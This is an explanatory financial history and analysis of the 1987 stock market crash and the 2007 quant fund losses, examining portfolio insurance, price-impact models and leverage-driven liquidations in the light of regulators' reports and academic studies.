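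The CFTC had a stake in the answer because the task force wanted one agency, preferably the Federal Reserve, to coordinate rules across the stock and futures markets. A finding against futures would have strengthened the case for taking power away from the CFTC. Its staff mostly defended futures and index arbitrage rather than portfolio insurance. They pointed out, for example, that fund managers would have sold stocks if they could not have sold futures. That may mean futures were not to blame, but a fund that sells stocks because its formula requires it is still using portfolio insurance.

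The same problem affects one of the CFTC staff's comparisons. The staff found that index arbitrage accounted for nearly 38 million shares sold on Monday, about 6 percent of the volume, while other computerized sales of whole baskets of stocks came to nearly 52 million shares. They took this as evidence that trading linked to futures was not the dominant force. But according to the task force, most of those other sales came from portfolio insurers who had switched from futures to stocks because futures had become so cheap.

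### Twenty percent or sixty percent

The reports' figures for portfolio insurers' selling on Monday look very different, partly because they divide similar amounts by different totals. Insurers sold about 34,000 futures contracts, which was 21 percent of all contracts traded but 43 percent of identified trading excluding market makers. The second figure gives a better idea of the insurers' share of trading among investors who wanted to change their holdings.

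*Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* cites an early CFTC count, based on 16 firms, in which portfolio insurers made 12 to 24 percent of S&P 500 futures sales. Miller and colleagues instead compared the insurers' futures sales with total stock sales on the New York Stock Exchange and found that they equaled 20 to 30 percent of that total. They concluded that other investors had sold three to five times as much as the insurers. This comparison leaves out the stock that insurers sold directly.

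The SEC's staff released a study of the crash on February 2, 1988 (Ruder 1988). By the staff's figures, which Miller and colleagues quote, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage together made up no more than 20 percent of Monday's trading in S&P 500 stocks. Their share rose to as much as 40 percent between 1:00 and 2:00 p.m., and to more than 60 percent in three ten-minute periods within that hour.

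Miller and colleagues replied that trades happen one after another, so anyone who picks a short enough period can find one in which insurers did almost all the trading. They were right about the ten-minute figures, but the 40 percent is harder to dismiss because it covers a full hour in the middle of a steep fall. Even so, a large share of the trading does not show that insurers caused the fall, since their formulas made them sell more whenever prices dropped for any reason.

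The SEC and the Chicago committee both had interests at stake. The SEC oversaw the stock exchanges, whose systems had struggled, and blaming futures trading would have drawn attention away from them. The Chicago exchange made its money from futures and had chosen the committee's members, including Myron Scholes, whose option formula was the basis of portfolio insurance. The committee recommended against banning portfolio insurance or index arbitrage, but it accepted that the insurers had sold heavily. It also said that fear of further insurance sales might have mattered as much as the sales themselves, though it thought such fear difficult to document.

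After the crash, the SEC staff worried that the market had stayed volatile. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile Since the Crash* quotes their view that October had not been "merely a dramatic one-time reevaluation". The CFTC staff drew the opposite lesson from the same weeks, because prices kept swinging after the insurers and arbitrageurs had largely stopped trading. *Financial Markets* (1988), by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

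### The crash in other countries

Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, but stocks crashed almost everywhere. In *The International Crash of October 1987*, Roll (1988) compared 23 national markets over the whole month. Nineteen fell more than 20 percent. The American market had the fifth-smallest fall in local currencies, but only the eleventh-smallest in a common currency. In simple comparisons, markets with computer-directed trading fell less than those without it.

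Roll found that each market's *beta* explained the size of its fall far better than its trading rules did. Beta measures how strongly a market usually moves with the world index. A market with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 15 percent when the index falls 10 percent. Roll estimated the betas using monthly returns from the start of 1981 to September 1987, so the crash did not influence them.

Meltzer (1988), an economist who opposed new trading restrictions, noted in the newspaper column *Learning From the London Market* that London had very little portfolio insurance but fell by about as much as New York. So a market can fall this far without much portfolio insurance of its own.

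The decline could still have started with portfolio insurance abroad. Beta can explain why one country's market fell more than another's in a worldwide decline, but not what set off the decline. Roll could compare only monthly falls and features of each market, and had no record of who sold. *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* also finds the worldwide similarity hard to reconcile with a cause confined to one country, but does not rule out that the crash spread from one country to the others.

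The order of events does not settle whether portfolio insurance drove the fall either. Asian markets other than Japan's fell sharply on October 19 before New York opened, and London was down 10 percent by midday there. These investors could not have been reacting to Monday's selling in New York, but they had all seen Friday's record drop, when American portfolio insurers had sold more than $2 billion of futures. A storm had closed London on Friday, so Monday's prices there also reflected Friday's bad news. Some of the sellers in London were American, including one mutual fund group that sold just under $90 million of American shares there before New York opened.

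Japan fits the idea of contagion better. Tokyo fell only 2.5 percent on Monday, before New York's crash, and almost 15 percent the next day. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui, 1988) surveyed Japanese institutional investors and found that the fall in American stock prices had been the main thing on their minds. The paper concludes that events in the United States were the immediate cause of the crash in Japan.

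### What investors thought they were doing

Trading records show what people sold but not why. During the week of the crash, Robert Shiller mailed questionnaires to 3,000 individual and institutional investors in America, and 889 replied. They didn't single out any news story from the Monday of the crash or the weekend before as the reason for selling. They gave more weight to the fall in prices, and about two thirds thought psychology explained the crash better than profits or interest rates did.

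People who answer such a survey may misremember their reasons or adopt an explanation from the newspapers, and more than two thirds of recipients did not reply. Shiller also came to the survey having long argued that stock prices move too much for economic news to explain. But the answers fit the trading record in one respect. Investors had clear news to react to on Wednesday, but by Monday the biggest news was that prices had fallen.

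This weakens the case that portfolio insurance was necessary for the crash, because people without any formula also sold in response to falling prices. It also means that the insurers' sales, by lowering prices, could have prompted other investors to sell, including investors in Tokyo who had no way of knowing who had sold or why.

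## How could so little selling move prices so far?

Portfolio insurers made a large part of the sales on October 19, 1987, but they sold only a tiny fraction of all American stock. Leland and Rubinstein (1988), in *Comments on the Market Crash*, put it at 0.2 percent of the total value, and asked whether the sale of one share in 500 could make the market fall 20 percent. Their firm had sold portfolio insurance, so they had reason to doubt that it caused the crash, but their figure is about right. Insurers sold roughly $6 billion of stock and futures, and American stocks were worth about $3.5 trillion that morning.

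Economists express the puzzle in terms of the *price elasticity of demand*, which is the percentage increase in the amount of stock investors want to hold divided by the percentage fall in its price. If prices must fall 20 percent before investors will take 0.2 percent more stock, the elasticity is 0.01. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) reports that published estimates for individual stocks run from 1 to 3,000. Even at the lowest of these, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by only 0.2 percent.

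The standard theory of stock prices implies an even smaller effect. Investors expect stocks to return 5 to 7 percent a year more than safe assets, as a reward for bearing the risk of the whole market. A buyer who takes on a small fraction of that risk for a few days should need only a tiny discount. In Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government, Leland put the elasticity in the standard model at about 17. At that elasticity, the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by 0.012 percent, or about a quarter of a point on the Dow.

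Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz reached a similar result in 1989 with a model of a competitive market. Kyle and Obizhaeva report that the effect of the insurers' sales in that model was about a third of one percent, roughly 100 times smaller than the 32 percent the Dow lost between October 14 and its low on October 20. Merton Miller, who had led the Chicago exchange's inquiry, wrote in 1991 that no study of how stock prices respond to sales supported an effect as large as that fall.

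The Presidential Task Force had applied the same reasoning to the crash of 1929. It calculated that forced sales by investors who had borrowed to buy stock could have caused that crash only if the elasticity were 0.3, which it considered unreasonably low. But its own explanation of the 1987 crash requires an elasticity far below 0.3.

Leland and Rubinstein wrote that anyone who blamed either a few large traders or a market panic had to reject the standard model. They did not conclude that the task force must be wrong, and they wrote that only a limited pool of investors is available to buy at any one time. News about companies can change prices without much trading, but nobody has identified news from that Monday that would justify a 20 percent fall.

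### A fall that feeds on itself

One possible answer is that the insurers' sales triggered more sales. Suppose that each 1 percent fall in prices makes insurers sell enough to cause a further fall of k percent. That second fall causes a third of k², and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

An initial fall of 1 percent becomes 2 percent if k is 0.5, 5 percent if k is 0.8, and 10 percent if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, so the sum has no limit. Prices then keep falling until the insurers run out of stock or stop following the rule, or until other investors step in.

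The formula also shows how a market could become fragile without anyone noticing. Falls only double in size as k rises from 0 to 0.5, but they become enormous as k approaches 1. The amount of insured stock more than quadrupled in 1987, so k could have risen a lot between one market dip and the next.

In practice, k changes during a crash. It shrinks as insured funds sell, because they have less stock left to sell after the next fall. It grows if buyers leave, because each sale then moves the price further.

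However, feedback alone cannot answer Leland and Rubinstein. With $60 billion of insured stock, a 10 percent fall required about $12 billion of sales, or 0.34 percent of the market. If the elasticity is 1, those sales lower prices by another 0.34 percent, so k is only 0.034, and a 10 percent fall would become 10.4 percent. For k to reach 0.5, each dollar of sales would have to move prices about 15 times as much. The remaining question is why other investors wanted such a large discount to buy the stock.

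### Buyers who had not set money aside

Potential buyers may not have had enough cash ready. Two months before the crash, Grossman had used a three-date model to describe how this could happen.

At date 1, a fraction f of investors commit to portfolio insurance. At the same time, investors who might later buy from them decide how much money to keep available. Grossman calls these potential buyers *market timers* and includes market makers among them. Keeping money available is costly. A pension fund that invests in mortgages, for example, earns more than it would on cash, but it cannot sell the mortgages quickly when stocks become cheap.

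At date 2, everyone learns good or bad news about companies. If the news is bad, insured investors sell. In Grossman's example, an investor has $1,000 to invest in a $10 stock and wants to end with at least $900. To copy a put, the investor starts with about 69 shares, cuts this to 34 if the price drops to $9, and raises it to 97 if the price climbs to $11. Most other shareholders keep what they have, so the market timers must buy what the insured investors sell. The less money the market timers have available, the further the price has to fall.

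At date 3, the price returns to the level that the companies' prospects justify. Market timers who bought cheaply at date 2 make a profit, and the prospect of that profit is why they kept money available at date 1.

But market timers can only prepare properly if they know what share of investors use portfolio insurance. Suppose that half the time nobody uses it, and the other half most investors do. Market timers who know which situation they are in can set aside a little money or a lot, and prices stay fairly steady. If they don't know, they set aside an amount in between, which is more than they need when nobody has insurance and too little when most investors do.

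The price of an exchange-traded put would show market timers how many people plan to sell in a falling market. If the price is too low given the price swings that insured investors will cause, those investors will buy the put instead of copying it by selling stock as prices fall, which drives the put's price up. If the price is too high, other traders will sell puts and copy them to cover their obligation, which drives the price down. Market timers who see a high price can expect to profit from having money ready, but they get no such signal when investors copy puts instead of buying them.

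Grossman valued traded puts for the warning they would give, but they would not have removed the selling itself. Krause explains in *Hedging and market crashes* that firms that sell puts often protect themselves by selling the stock short, in amounts that depend on its price. The pressure to sell therefore moves from the pension fund to the firm that sold it the put.

Grossman did not predict a crash, and wrote that the problem might not exist yet and might never exist. He also noted that if the use of portfolio insurance grew slowly, market timers could learn about it by watching how much prices swung. In 1987 its use grew quickly, and there was little sign of trouble in the market until October.

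The crash of 1929 gives some support to the idea that prices fall less when buyers have been warned of forced sales. The Federal Reserve and the New York Stock Exchange published figures on loans to brokers, so investors knew that falling prices could force heavy sales, and some kept money ready to buy. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that forced sales in the last week of October 1929 equaled 1.1 percent of a year's national income, about four times the insurers' share in 1987. Yet stocks fell 25 percent that week, less than in 1987. The comparison is loose because New York banks also bought stocks to support prices and took over some of the loans, which spread the sales over several weeks.

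What investors already knew in 1987 weakens Grossman's explanation. In a longer 2019 draft of *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva point out that estimates of insured assets were available before the crash. John Phelan, the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, had popularized the term "market meltdown" for a cascade of sales by portfolio insurers. SEC staff had described such a cascade in a study published months before the crash, but thought it a remote possibility. On July 23, Leland told a congressional committee that a 100-point fall in the Dow could require insurers to sell $4 billion.

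So anyone who looked could have made a rough estimate of f. Leland later thought that most people in the market were only vaguely aware of it. Both may be true, since an estimate in a regulator's study does not prompt a pension fund to keep cash ready as an expensive put might. But the simple version of the model, in which buyers cannot know how much selling to expect, does not fit 1987 well.

### Announcing sales in advance

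If the danger came from hidden plans, portfolio insurers could have revealed theirs, because they sell according to a formula and have no secret information about companies to protect. An informed speculator would lose by revealing a planned trade, because others would trade on the same information first.

Some portfolio insurers had already tried announcing their trades in advance. Kidder Peabody, which traded for LOR, would announce that after a set time it would bring a large sell order to the trading floor and accept the best price offered. Traders called this *sunshine trading*. Exchange rules against arranging trades in advance kept the firm from announcing its plans in full. Grossman wanted the exchanges to go further by collecting orders that took effect only if prices reached certain levels, and publishing the totals without naming anyone. A trader could then see that heavy selling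 would start if the index dropped another 2 percent, and find buyers before that happened.

After the crash, Robert Ferguson and LOR's John O'Brien proposed contracts that would commit other investors in advance to buy from insurers at set prices. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) describes this and similar plans, as well as the main objection to sunshine trading, or announcing orders in advance. Other traders could sell before the announced orders were carried out, much as some institutions apparently sold ahead of insurers in the days before October 19.

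In a 1991 model of pre-announced trading, Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer found that larger announced orders drew in a larger proportion of speculators, who helped absorb them. This suggests that a public announcement could work better than what happened in 1987, when a few traders guessed the insurers' plans and most potential buyers did not. But traders in the model do not face the delays and failing links between markets that traders faced on October 19.

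As a real-world example, Leland cites the Japanese government's sale of more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company Nippon Telegraph and Telephone in October 1988. That was four times what portfolio insurers had sold on the day of the crash, yet the price barely moved. Everyone knew that the government was selling to privatize the company. The example shows that a huge sale need not cause a crash, but it is weaker evidence about portfolio insurance, because insurers have to sell when prices are already falling, while a government can choose a calm day.

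### Mistaking a rule for bad news

Investors with plenty of cash may still refuse to buy after prices fall, because they fear that the sellers know something they don't. Gennotte and Leland (1990) modeled this fear in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. In their model, some investors have better information about what stocks are worth, and the rest try to infer that information from prices. When a stock's price falls, the less informed investors also lower their estimate of its value, so they no longer see much of a bargain and buy little.

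A mechanical seller can do great damage in such a market. The table shows how, using made-up numbers for a market with 100 shares. Insured funds want fewer shares as the price falls. Other investors want more, but only three more for each $5 drop, because they suspect bad news. The last column shows what happens if these investors become slightly more cautious and want two fewer shares at every price.

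| Price | Insured funds want | Others want | Total | Total after others want 2 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 98 |
| $95 | 18 | 83 | 101 | 99 |
| $90 | 13 | 86 | 99 | 97 |
| $85 | 8 | 89 | 97 | 95 |
| $80 | 5 | 92 | 97 | 95 |
| $75 | 4 | 95 | 99 | 97 |
| $70 | 4 | 98 | 102 | 100 |

At first, investors want exactly 100 shares at $100, so the price can stay there. After the small change, the price has to drop to $70 before they again want all 100. On the way down, insured funds sell faster than other investors buy, so investors want fewer than 100 shares in total at every price in between. If the insured funds had kept their 20 shares, the price would have dropped only to about $97.

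Now suppose the other investors know that the insured funds are selling because of a rule. They have no reason to suspect bad news, so they might want ten more shares for each $5 drop instead of three. The price then settles at about $99, even though the insured funds follow the same rule as before.

In Gennotte and Leland's model, prices fall 30 percent if 5 percent of the market is insured and nobody else knows the insurers' plans. If everyone knows, they fall only 1 percent, according to Jacobs. In 1987, other investors knew something about the plans, but not everything. Portfolio insurance also covered only about 2 percent of the market that October, rather than 5 percent. Counting investors who had less formal rules for selling after a fall could bring the share closer to 5 percent. Shiller found that such rules were more common than portfolio insurance, but nobody knows how much stock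 those investors held.

The model explains several things about October 1987 that are hard to attribute to a simple shortage of cash. Reporters and investors spent Monday looking for the news behind the fall. Large pension funds had the assets to buy stocks at a 20 percent discount but held back. In his Foresight review, Leland also argues that if market makers had merely run out of money, prices should have recovered within days. They stayed low, which makes sense if investors still believed that something bad had happened to the economy.

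Prices would also have recovered slowly if investors had good reason to think that stocks were worth less, as the futures regulator's staff concluded. Leland, who had invented portfolio insurance, also had a personal stake in his own explanation. Under it, portfolio insurance could cause a crash, but the fault lay with other investors' ignorance of the strategy, not with the strategy itself. Still, of the models from the years around the crash, this one comes closest to what buyers seem to have done that day.

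### When buying looks like good news

Portfolio insurers also buy as prices rise, and other investors can misread that too. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, argue that this misreading made stocks too expensive before the crash. In their model, traders set prices by inferring a stock's value from the orders they see. If they underestimate how many investors are buying by formula, they mistake those purchases for purchases by people with good news.

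Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $110 or $90, so it trades at $100. Traders see heavy buying, which they believe is four times as likely if the share is worth $110 as if it is worth $90. They raise the chance of $110 from 50 to 80 percent, and the price goes to $106. Later they discover that the buyers were portfolio insurers, who would have bought either way. The buying was therefore not evidence of the share's value, and the price returns to $100. It has dropped almost 6 percent without any bad news about the company.

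This model avoids the puzzle about the size of the sales, because the insurers' selling only had to reveal how many of them there were. It did not have to be large enough to push prices down by itself. The model also explains why prices did not bounce back, because in it the prices before the crash were the wrong ones. And it fits the task force's finding that insured pension funds moved money into stocks as the market rose.

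It is less clear why the discovery would have come so suddenly. The insurers' heavy selling since Wednesday may have alerted other traders, but estimates of their assets had been public for months. The argument also does not by itself explain why stocks fell as far in countries that had little portfolio insurance. The American insurers' purchases could have misled investors about American companies, but probably not about Australian ones, unless investors abroad were following prices in New York.

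### Measuring the impact of large sales

Kyle and Obizhaeva dispute that the insurers sold only a small amount. Their argument is about how to apply evidence from individual stocks to the whole market. Kyle had worked on the staff of the Presidential Task Force, so he too had a connection to one side of the dispute.

Most economists assumed that selling 5 percent of a day's trading volume would affect the whole market no more than it would affect a single stock. Kyle and Obizhaeva measure time by the arrival of large, separate decisions to buy or sell, which they call *bets*. By their estimate, bets arrive about 225 times as fast in the whole market as in a stock near the bottom of the S&P 500, so one day in the market corresponds to about 225 days in that stock. Selling 5 percent of the market's daily volume is then like selling 5 percent of the stock's volume every day for 225 days. That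 is more than eleven full days of the stock's trading volume, and anyone selling that much would expect to move the price.

Their formula for the fall in price is 1 − e^(−D), where

D = 0.0005 × (V ÷ $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ ÷ 0.02)^(4/3) × q.

V is the normal daily trading volume in 2005 dollars, σ is the daily volatility, and q is the amount sold as a percentage of normal daily volume. The number 0.0005 comes from more than 400,000 orders that institutions placed between 2001 and 2005 to move their portfolios from one manager to another. These orders have little to do with news about a company, so they give a fairly clean measure of how much a sale itself moves the price.

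In 1987, trading in stocks and futures normally totaled about $20.6 billion a day, or $31.7 billion in 2005 dollars, which makes the volume term about 9.25. Daily volatility was 1.35 percent, which makes the volatility term 0.59. Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion over four days, or 67 percent of a normal day's volume. Multiplying everything gives a D of about 0.18, which means a predicted fall of about 17 percent. The conventional method predicts a fall of 0.6 percent, and the actual fall was 32 percent.

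Kyle and Obizhaeva applied the formula to five crashes for which they could find the amount sold:

| Event | Actual fall | Their formula | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1929 | 25% | 46% | 1.4% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 32% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Futures sales by George Soros, October 22, 1987 | 22% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale's sale of a rogue trader's positions, 2008 | 9% | 11% | 0.4% |
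| "Flash crash" of May 2010 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Their formula is much more accurate than the conventional method in every case, but it is still far off in several. They suggest that the speed of selling explains these errors. The forced sales of 1929 took weeks, while the sales by Soros and the seller in 2010 took minutes, and prices recovered almost as fast. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the table because the formula has no term for speed.

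The result for 1987 also depends on applying the formula to a sale much larger than those in the data. The formula makes the effect grow in proportion to the amount sold (apart from the final conversion to a percentage). Many traders instead use a square-root rule, in which a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as much. Kyle and Obizhaeva acknowledge that a square-root version fits their data on ordinary orders somewhat better, although the proportional version does slightly better for the very largest orders in the most active stocks. With the 1987 figures, their square-root version predicts a fall of only about 1.3 percent.

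Other choices matter less. Using volume and volatility from longer periods before the crash lowers the prediction to between 12 and 14 percent. If American stocks traded as part of one world market with twice the volume, the prediction would drop to about 11 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva raise this possibility in their reply to Roll but leave it for later research.

They attribute the rest of the 32 percent fall to the bad news on October 14 and to the breakdown of trading between stocks and futures. Part of the gap also comes from measuring the fall at the market's lowest point. The Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, which was 20 to 24 percent below the roughly 2,500 it stood at before the decline and closer to the 17 percent the formula predicts.

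The estimate also gives a rough value for k. If insurers' sales caused 17 points of a 32-point fall, k was about 0.5, and portfolio insurance roughly doubled a fall that would otherwise have been about 15 percent. On the lowest estimate, 12 points, it turned a 20 percent fall into a 32 percent one. Either is more believable than insurers causing the whole crash or almost none of it. But the formula does not explain why buyers wanted such a large discount. The best available explanation is Gennotte and Leland's, that buyers mistook mechanical selling for bad news.

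The strategy could have done more damage if everyone had followed it. Leland had told Congress that a fall of about 4 percent might require $4 billion of sales. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that sales of that size in July 1987 would have lowered prices by almost another 4 percent, which puts k just below 1. In October, insurers sold only about $1.7 billion for each 4 percentage points the market fell, partly because clients and traders overrode the formulas. LOR's trader warned on October 19 that placing all the program's orders would send the futures market to zero, and a colleague or adviser told him to hold back.

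## What happened to quantitative stock funds in August 2007?

Portfolio insurers sold in October 1987 because their formulas required selling after a fall. Many of the quant funds that lost money in August 2007 normally did the opposite, buying stocks that had just fallen and shorting those that had just risen. But they had borrowed heavily, and a fund that loses money on leveraged positions may have to close them regardless of its formula.

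### How a quant fund makes money

A quant fund ranks stocks by *factors*, measurable traits that have been associated with higher returns in the past. In a 2011 follow-up to their first paper, Khandani and Lo used five well-known factors. Three measure how cheap a stock is by comparing its price with the company's book value (assets minus debts), earnings or cash flow. The fourth, price momentum, is the stock's return over roughly the past year, excluding the latest month. The fifth, earnings momentum, is the latest growth in quarterly earnings, relative to how much that growth usually varies.

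A simple fund might rank 1,500 stocks by one of these factors, buy the top 150 and short the bottom 150. Suppose it holds $100 million on each side, and the market falls. The stocks it owns drop 4.8 percent and the stocks it has shorted drop 5.2 percent. The fund loses $4.8 million on the first group and makes $5.2 million on the second, for a net gain of $400,000. Most of the market's movement cancels out, and with 300 stocks, bad news about one company has little effect on the fund.

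The remaining profit is small, so the fund borrows to enlarge it. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as the sum of the long and short positions divided by the fund's capital. The fund in the example has leverage of 2 to 1 if its capital is $100 million, and 8 to 1 if its capital is $25 million. In a 2008 draft of the follow-up, they wrote that ratios between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 were common among such funds. The fastest traders borrowed the most because their returns looked the steadiest.

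### Buying yesterday's losers

Hedge funds do not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo began by simulating a fund that followed a very simple rule. It dates from academic work in 1990, some of it Lo's own. Each day, the investor's position in stock i is

−(1/N) × (Rᵢ − Rₘ).

N is the number of stocks, Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day, and Rₘ is the average return of all N stocks that day. A positive result means buying the stock and a negative one means shorting it. The long and short positions always sum to zero, and the stocks that moved furthest from the average get the largest positions.

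The table applies the rule to three stocks whose returns average −1 percent. The last column scales the positions to $100 long and $100 short.

| Stock | Yesterday's return | Return minus average | Result of the formula | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | +4% | −1.33% | short $80 |
| B | 0% | +1% | −0.33% | short $20 |
| C | −6% | −5% | +1.67% | long $100 |

The investor shorts B because it did better than the average, even though its price did not change. Suppose A then falls 1 percent, B stays where it is and C rises 1 percent. The investor makes $0.80 on A and $1 on C, a return of 1.8 percent on $100 of capital. If A instead rises 1 percent and C falls 1 percent, the investor loses 1.8 percent.

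This *contrarian* rule makes money when prices overshoot and then reverse. Some of yesterday's sellers of C may have been in a hurry and accepted a poor price. An investor who buys from them and waits is rewarded for acting as a market maker.

A market maker loses money when the selling continues. If a large fund needs three days to sell its shares in C, someone who buys after the first day will lose on the second and third. Khandani and Lo therefore use the rule to detect liquidations. When it loses heavily and no news explains the losses, somebody may be selling a large portfolio in a hurry.

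### Smaller profits and more borrowing

Khandani and Lo applied the rule to almost all American stocks priced between $5 and $2,000, from January 1995 to August 2007. Its average return shrank over those years. They also calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed each year to earn as much as it had in 1998 with leverage of 2 to 1:

leverage needed = 2 × (average return in 1998) ÷ (average return that year).

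| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | not calculated |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 to 1 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 to 1 |

No fund could have earned these returns. A gain of 1.38 percent a day comes to 345 percent a year, but the simulation leaves out trading costs and assumes the fund could trade almost 4,800 stocks every day without moving their prices. In *WARNING*, a paper on the limits of financial models, Lo and Mueller (2010) argue that a fund trying this in 1995 with $1 billion of capital and leverage of 10 to 1 would probably have lost money because its own trades would have moved prices against it. Most of the profit also came from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. In 1995, the rule earned 3.57 percent a day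 on the smallest tenth of stocks and 0.04 percent on the largest tenth.

The decline is more informative than the level. Lo and Mueller ask whether it was a statistical fluke or a sign of crowding. A fluke is unlikely to last twelve years, and money was certainly flowing in. At the start of 2007, hedge funds in one large database that both bought and shorted stocks managed more than $160 billion, the most on record. The decline may also have had other causes. In 2001, exchanges began quoting prices in pennies instead of eighths or sixteenths of a dollar, which cut the profit from market making for everyone. Share prices had also become less volatile, leaving fewer large moves to bet against.

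This calm encouraged borrowing. Khandani and Lo point out that these funds dampen price swings by buying stocks that have fallen and selling stocks that have risen. The lower volatility makes the strategy look safer, and managers use that to justify more leverage. The table shows the leverage a fund would have needed to keep its returns up, not what any fund actually borrowed.

### The week of August 6

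The trouble that summer was in mortgages. Two Bear Stearns funds that held mortgage-related investments collapsed in June, and the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its money in July. The quant funds mostly owned ordinary shares that traded on exchanges every day, so they seemed unlikely to be affected.

The table shows how the S&P 500 and the simulated fund performed in the second week of August. The last column assumes leverage of 8 to 1, which Khandani and Lo chose because it was roughly what a fund would have needed in 2006.

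| Day | S&P 500 | Simulated fund, 2 to 1 | Simulated fund, 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon., Aug. 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tue., Aug. 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wed., Aug. 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thu., Aug. 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Fri., Aug. 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

On Monday the simulated fund made money, and the daily figures showed no sign of trouble. Tuesday's loss was about twice a typical daily swing in 2006. Wednesday's loss was more than twice Tuesday's, even though the S&P 500 rose for the third day in a row. Bonds, currencies and commodities were fairly quiet on both days. On Thursday the index fell too, and by the close the fund with leverage of 8 to 1 had lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. On Friday it made most of that back, although the S&P 500 barely moved.

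Lo and Mueller calculate that a three-day loss of this size would occur once in 6.4 billion years if returns followed a bell curve with the volatility of 2006. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo criticize such statements. If an event that improbable under a model happens, the model is wrong, and in this case the past data contained no example of many similar funds selling at once.

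The losses were not confined to simulations. The *Wall Street Journal* reported these figures, which Khandani and Lo quote:

| Fund | Reported loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | more than 30% | the week of August 6 |
| Tykhe Capital's largest fund | about 20% | August to date |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | 18% | August 1 to 8 |
| A key fund of Renaissance Technologies | 8.7% | August to date |
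| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | 5.2% | August 1 to 8 |

All but the Goldman figure appeared on the morning of Friday, August 10, before the rebound. Over all of August, an index of market-neutral stock funds lost only 0.39 percent. The two sets of numbers are hard to compare because funds choose whether to report to hedge fund databases, and many of the funds in the headlines did not report to the one that Khandani and Lo used. Still, the index suggests that the typical market-neutral fund had only a small loss for the month.

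How a fund fared depended heavily on what it did before Friday. For example, a fund that began Tuesday with $100 of capital and kept its leverage at 8 to 1 would have had about $75 at Thursday's close and about $93 at Friday's. If it had halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have finished Friday with about $84, and if it had closed them all, it would have stayed at $75. Cutting risk after such losses was sensible for a single fund, which could not know that prices would turn the next morning.

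### From one fund's sales to other funds' losses

Khandani and Lo's *unwind hypothesis* is that someone hurriedly closed a large quant portfolio, which caused losses at similar funds, and that some of those funds then cut their own positions, which pushed the same prices further in the same direction.

Leverage makes the second round of trades large. Suppose a fund has $25 million of capital, $100 million of long positions and $100 million of short positions. The stocks it owns fall 2 percent and the stocks it has shorted rise 2 percent, so it loses $4 million. Its positions still add up to $200 million, but its capital is down to $21 million, so its leverage has risen from 8:1 to about 9.5:1. To get back to 8:1, it must reduce its positions to $168 million. That takes $32 million of trades, all of which hurt funds with the same positions.

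Keeping positions at eight times a fund's capital is nearly the same as following the constant-proportion rule of portfolio insurance, with a floor of zero and a multiple of 8. The quant funds had not bought insurance, but those that kept their leverage constant had to close positions after a loss, just as an insured pension fund did in 1987. Their stock-picking rules steadied prices in normal times, but after large losses their borrowing made prices less stable.

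Funds can lose money this way even if their stock-picking rules are sound. Khandani and Lo give an example based on the identification numbers that every American stock carries. Several large funds buy the stocks with odd numbers and short those with even numbers, although the numbers are unrelated to the companies' prospects. If one fund closes its positions quickly, the odd-numbered stocks fall, the even-numbered ones rise and the other funds lose money. Their losses depend on how large the closed positions are and how quickly the fund closes them, whatever the merits of the strategy.

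Several features of the week fit this explanation. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the sellers were probably not ordinary funds that only own stocks. The simulated losses were heaviest among mid-sized companies, where fast quant funds would have been most active, because the smallest stocks are hard to trade in bulk and the largest offered little profit. The rule even made money on all three days in the smallest tenth of stocks. The date also fits, because funds take several days to value their holdings after the end of a month, so August 7 may have been about when managers had to face their July losses on mortgages.

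Friday's rebound is the best evidence that hurried selling, rather than bad news about the stocks that quant funds owned, drove prices down. After bad news, prices should have stayed at Thursday's level. They recovered within a day, as they would if a hurried seller had finished or new buyers had noticed the bargains. The contrarian rule would also have added to the rebound if the funds using it still had the capital, because it calls for larger positions after larger price moves.

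Thursday is harder to interpret because either of two causes could account for the 3 percent drop in the S&P 500. Khandani and Lo suggest that by then many kinds of stock funds were cutting their positions, including some that did not sell stocks short, and that this helped to pull down the index. But the French bank BNP Paribas had just suspended withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments, and newspapers attributed the fall to that and the wider mortgage crisis.

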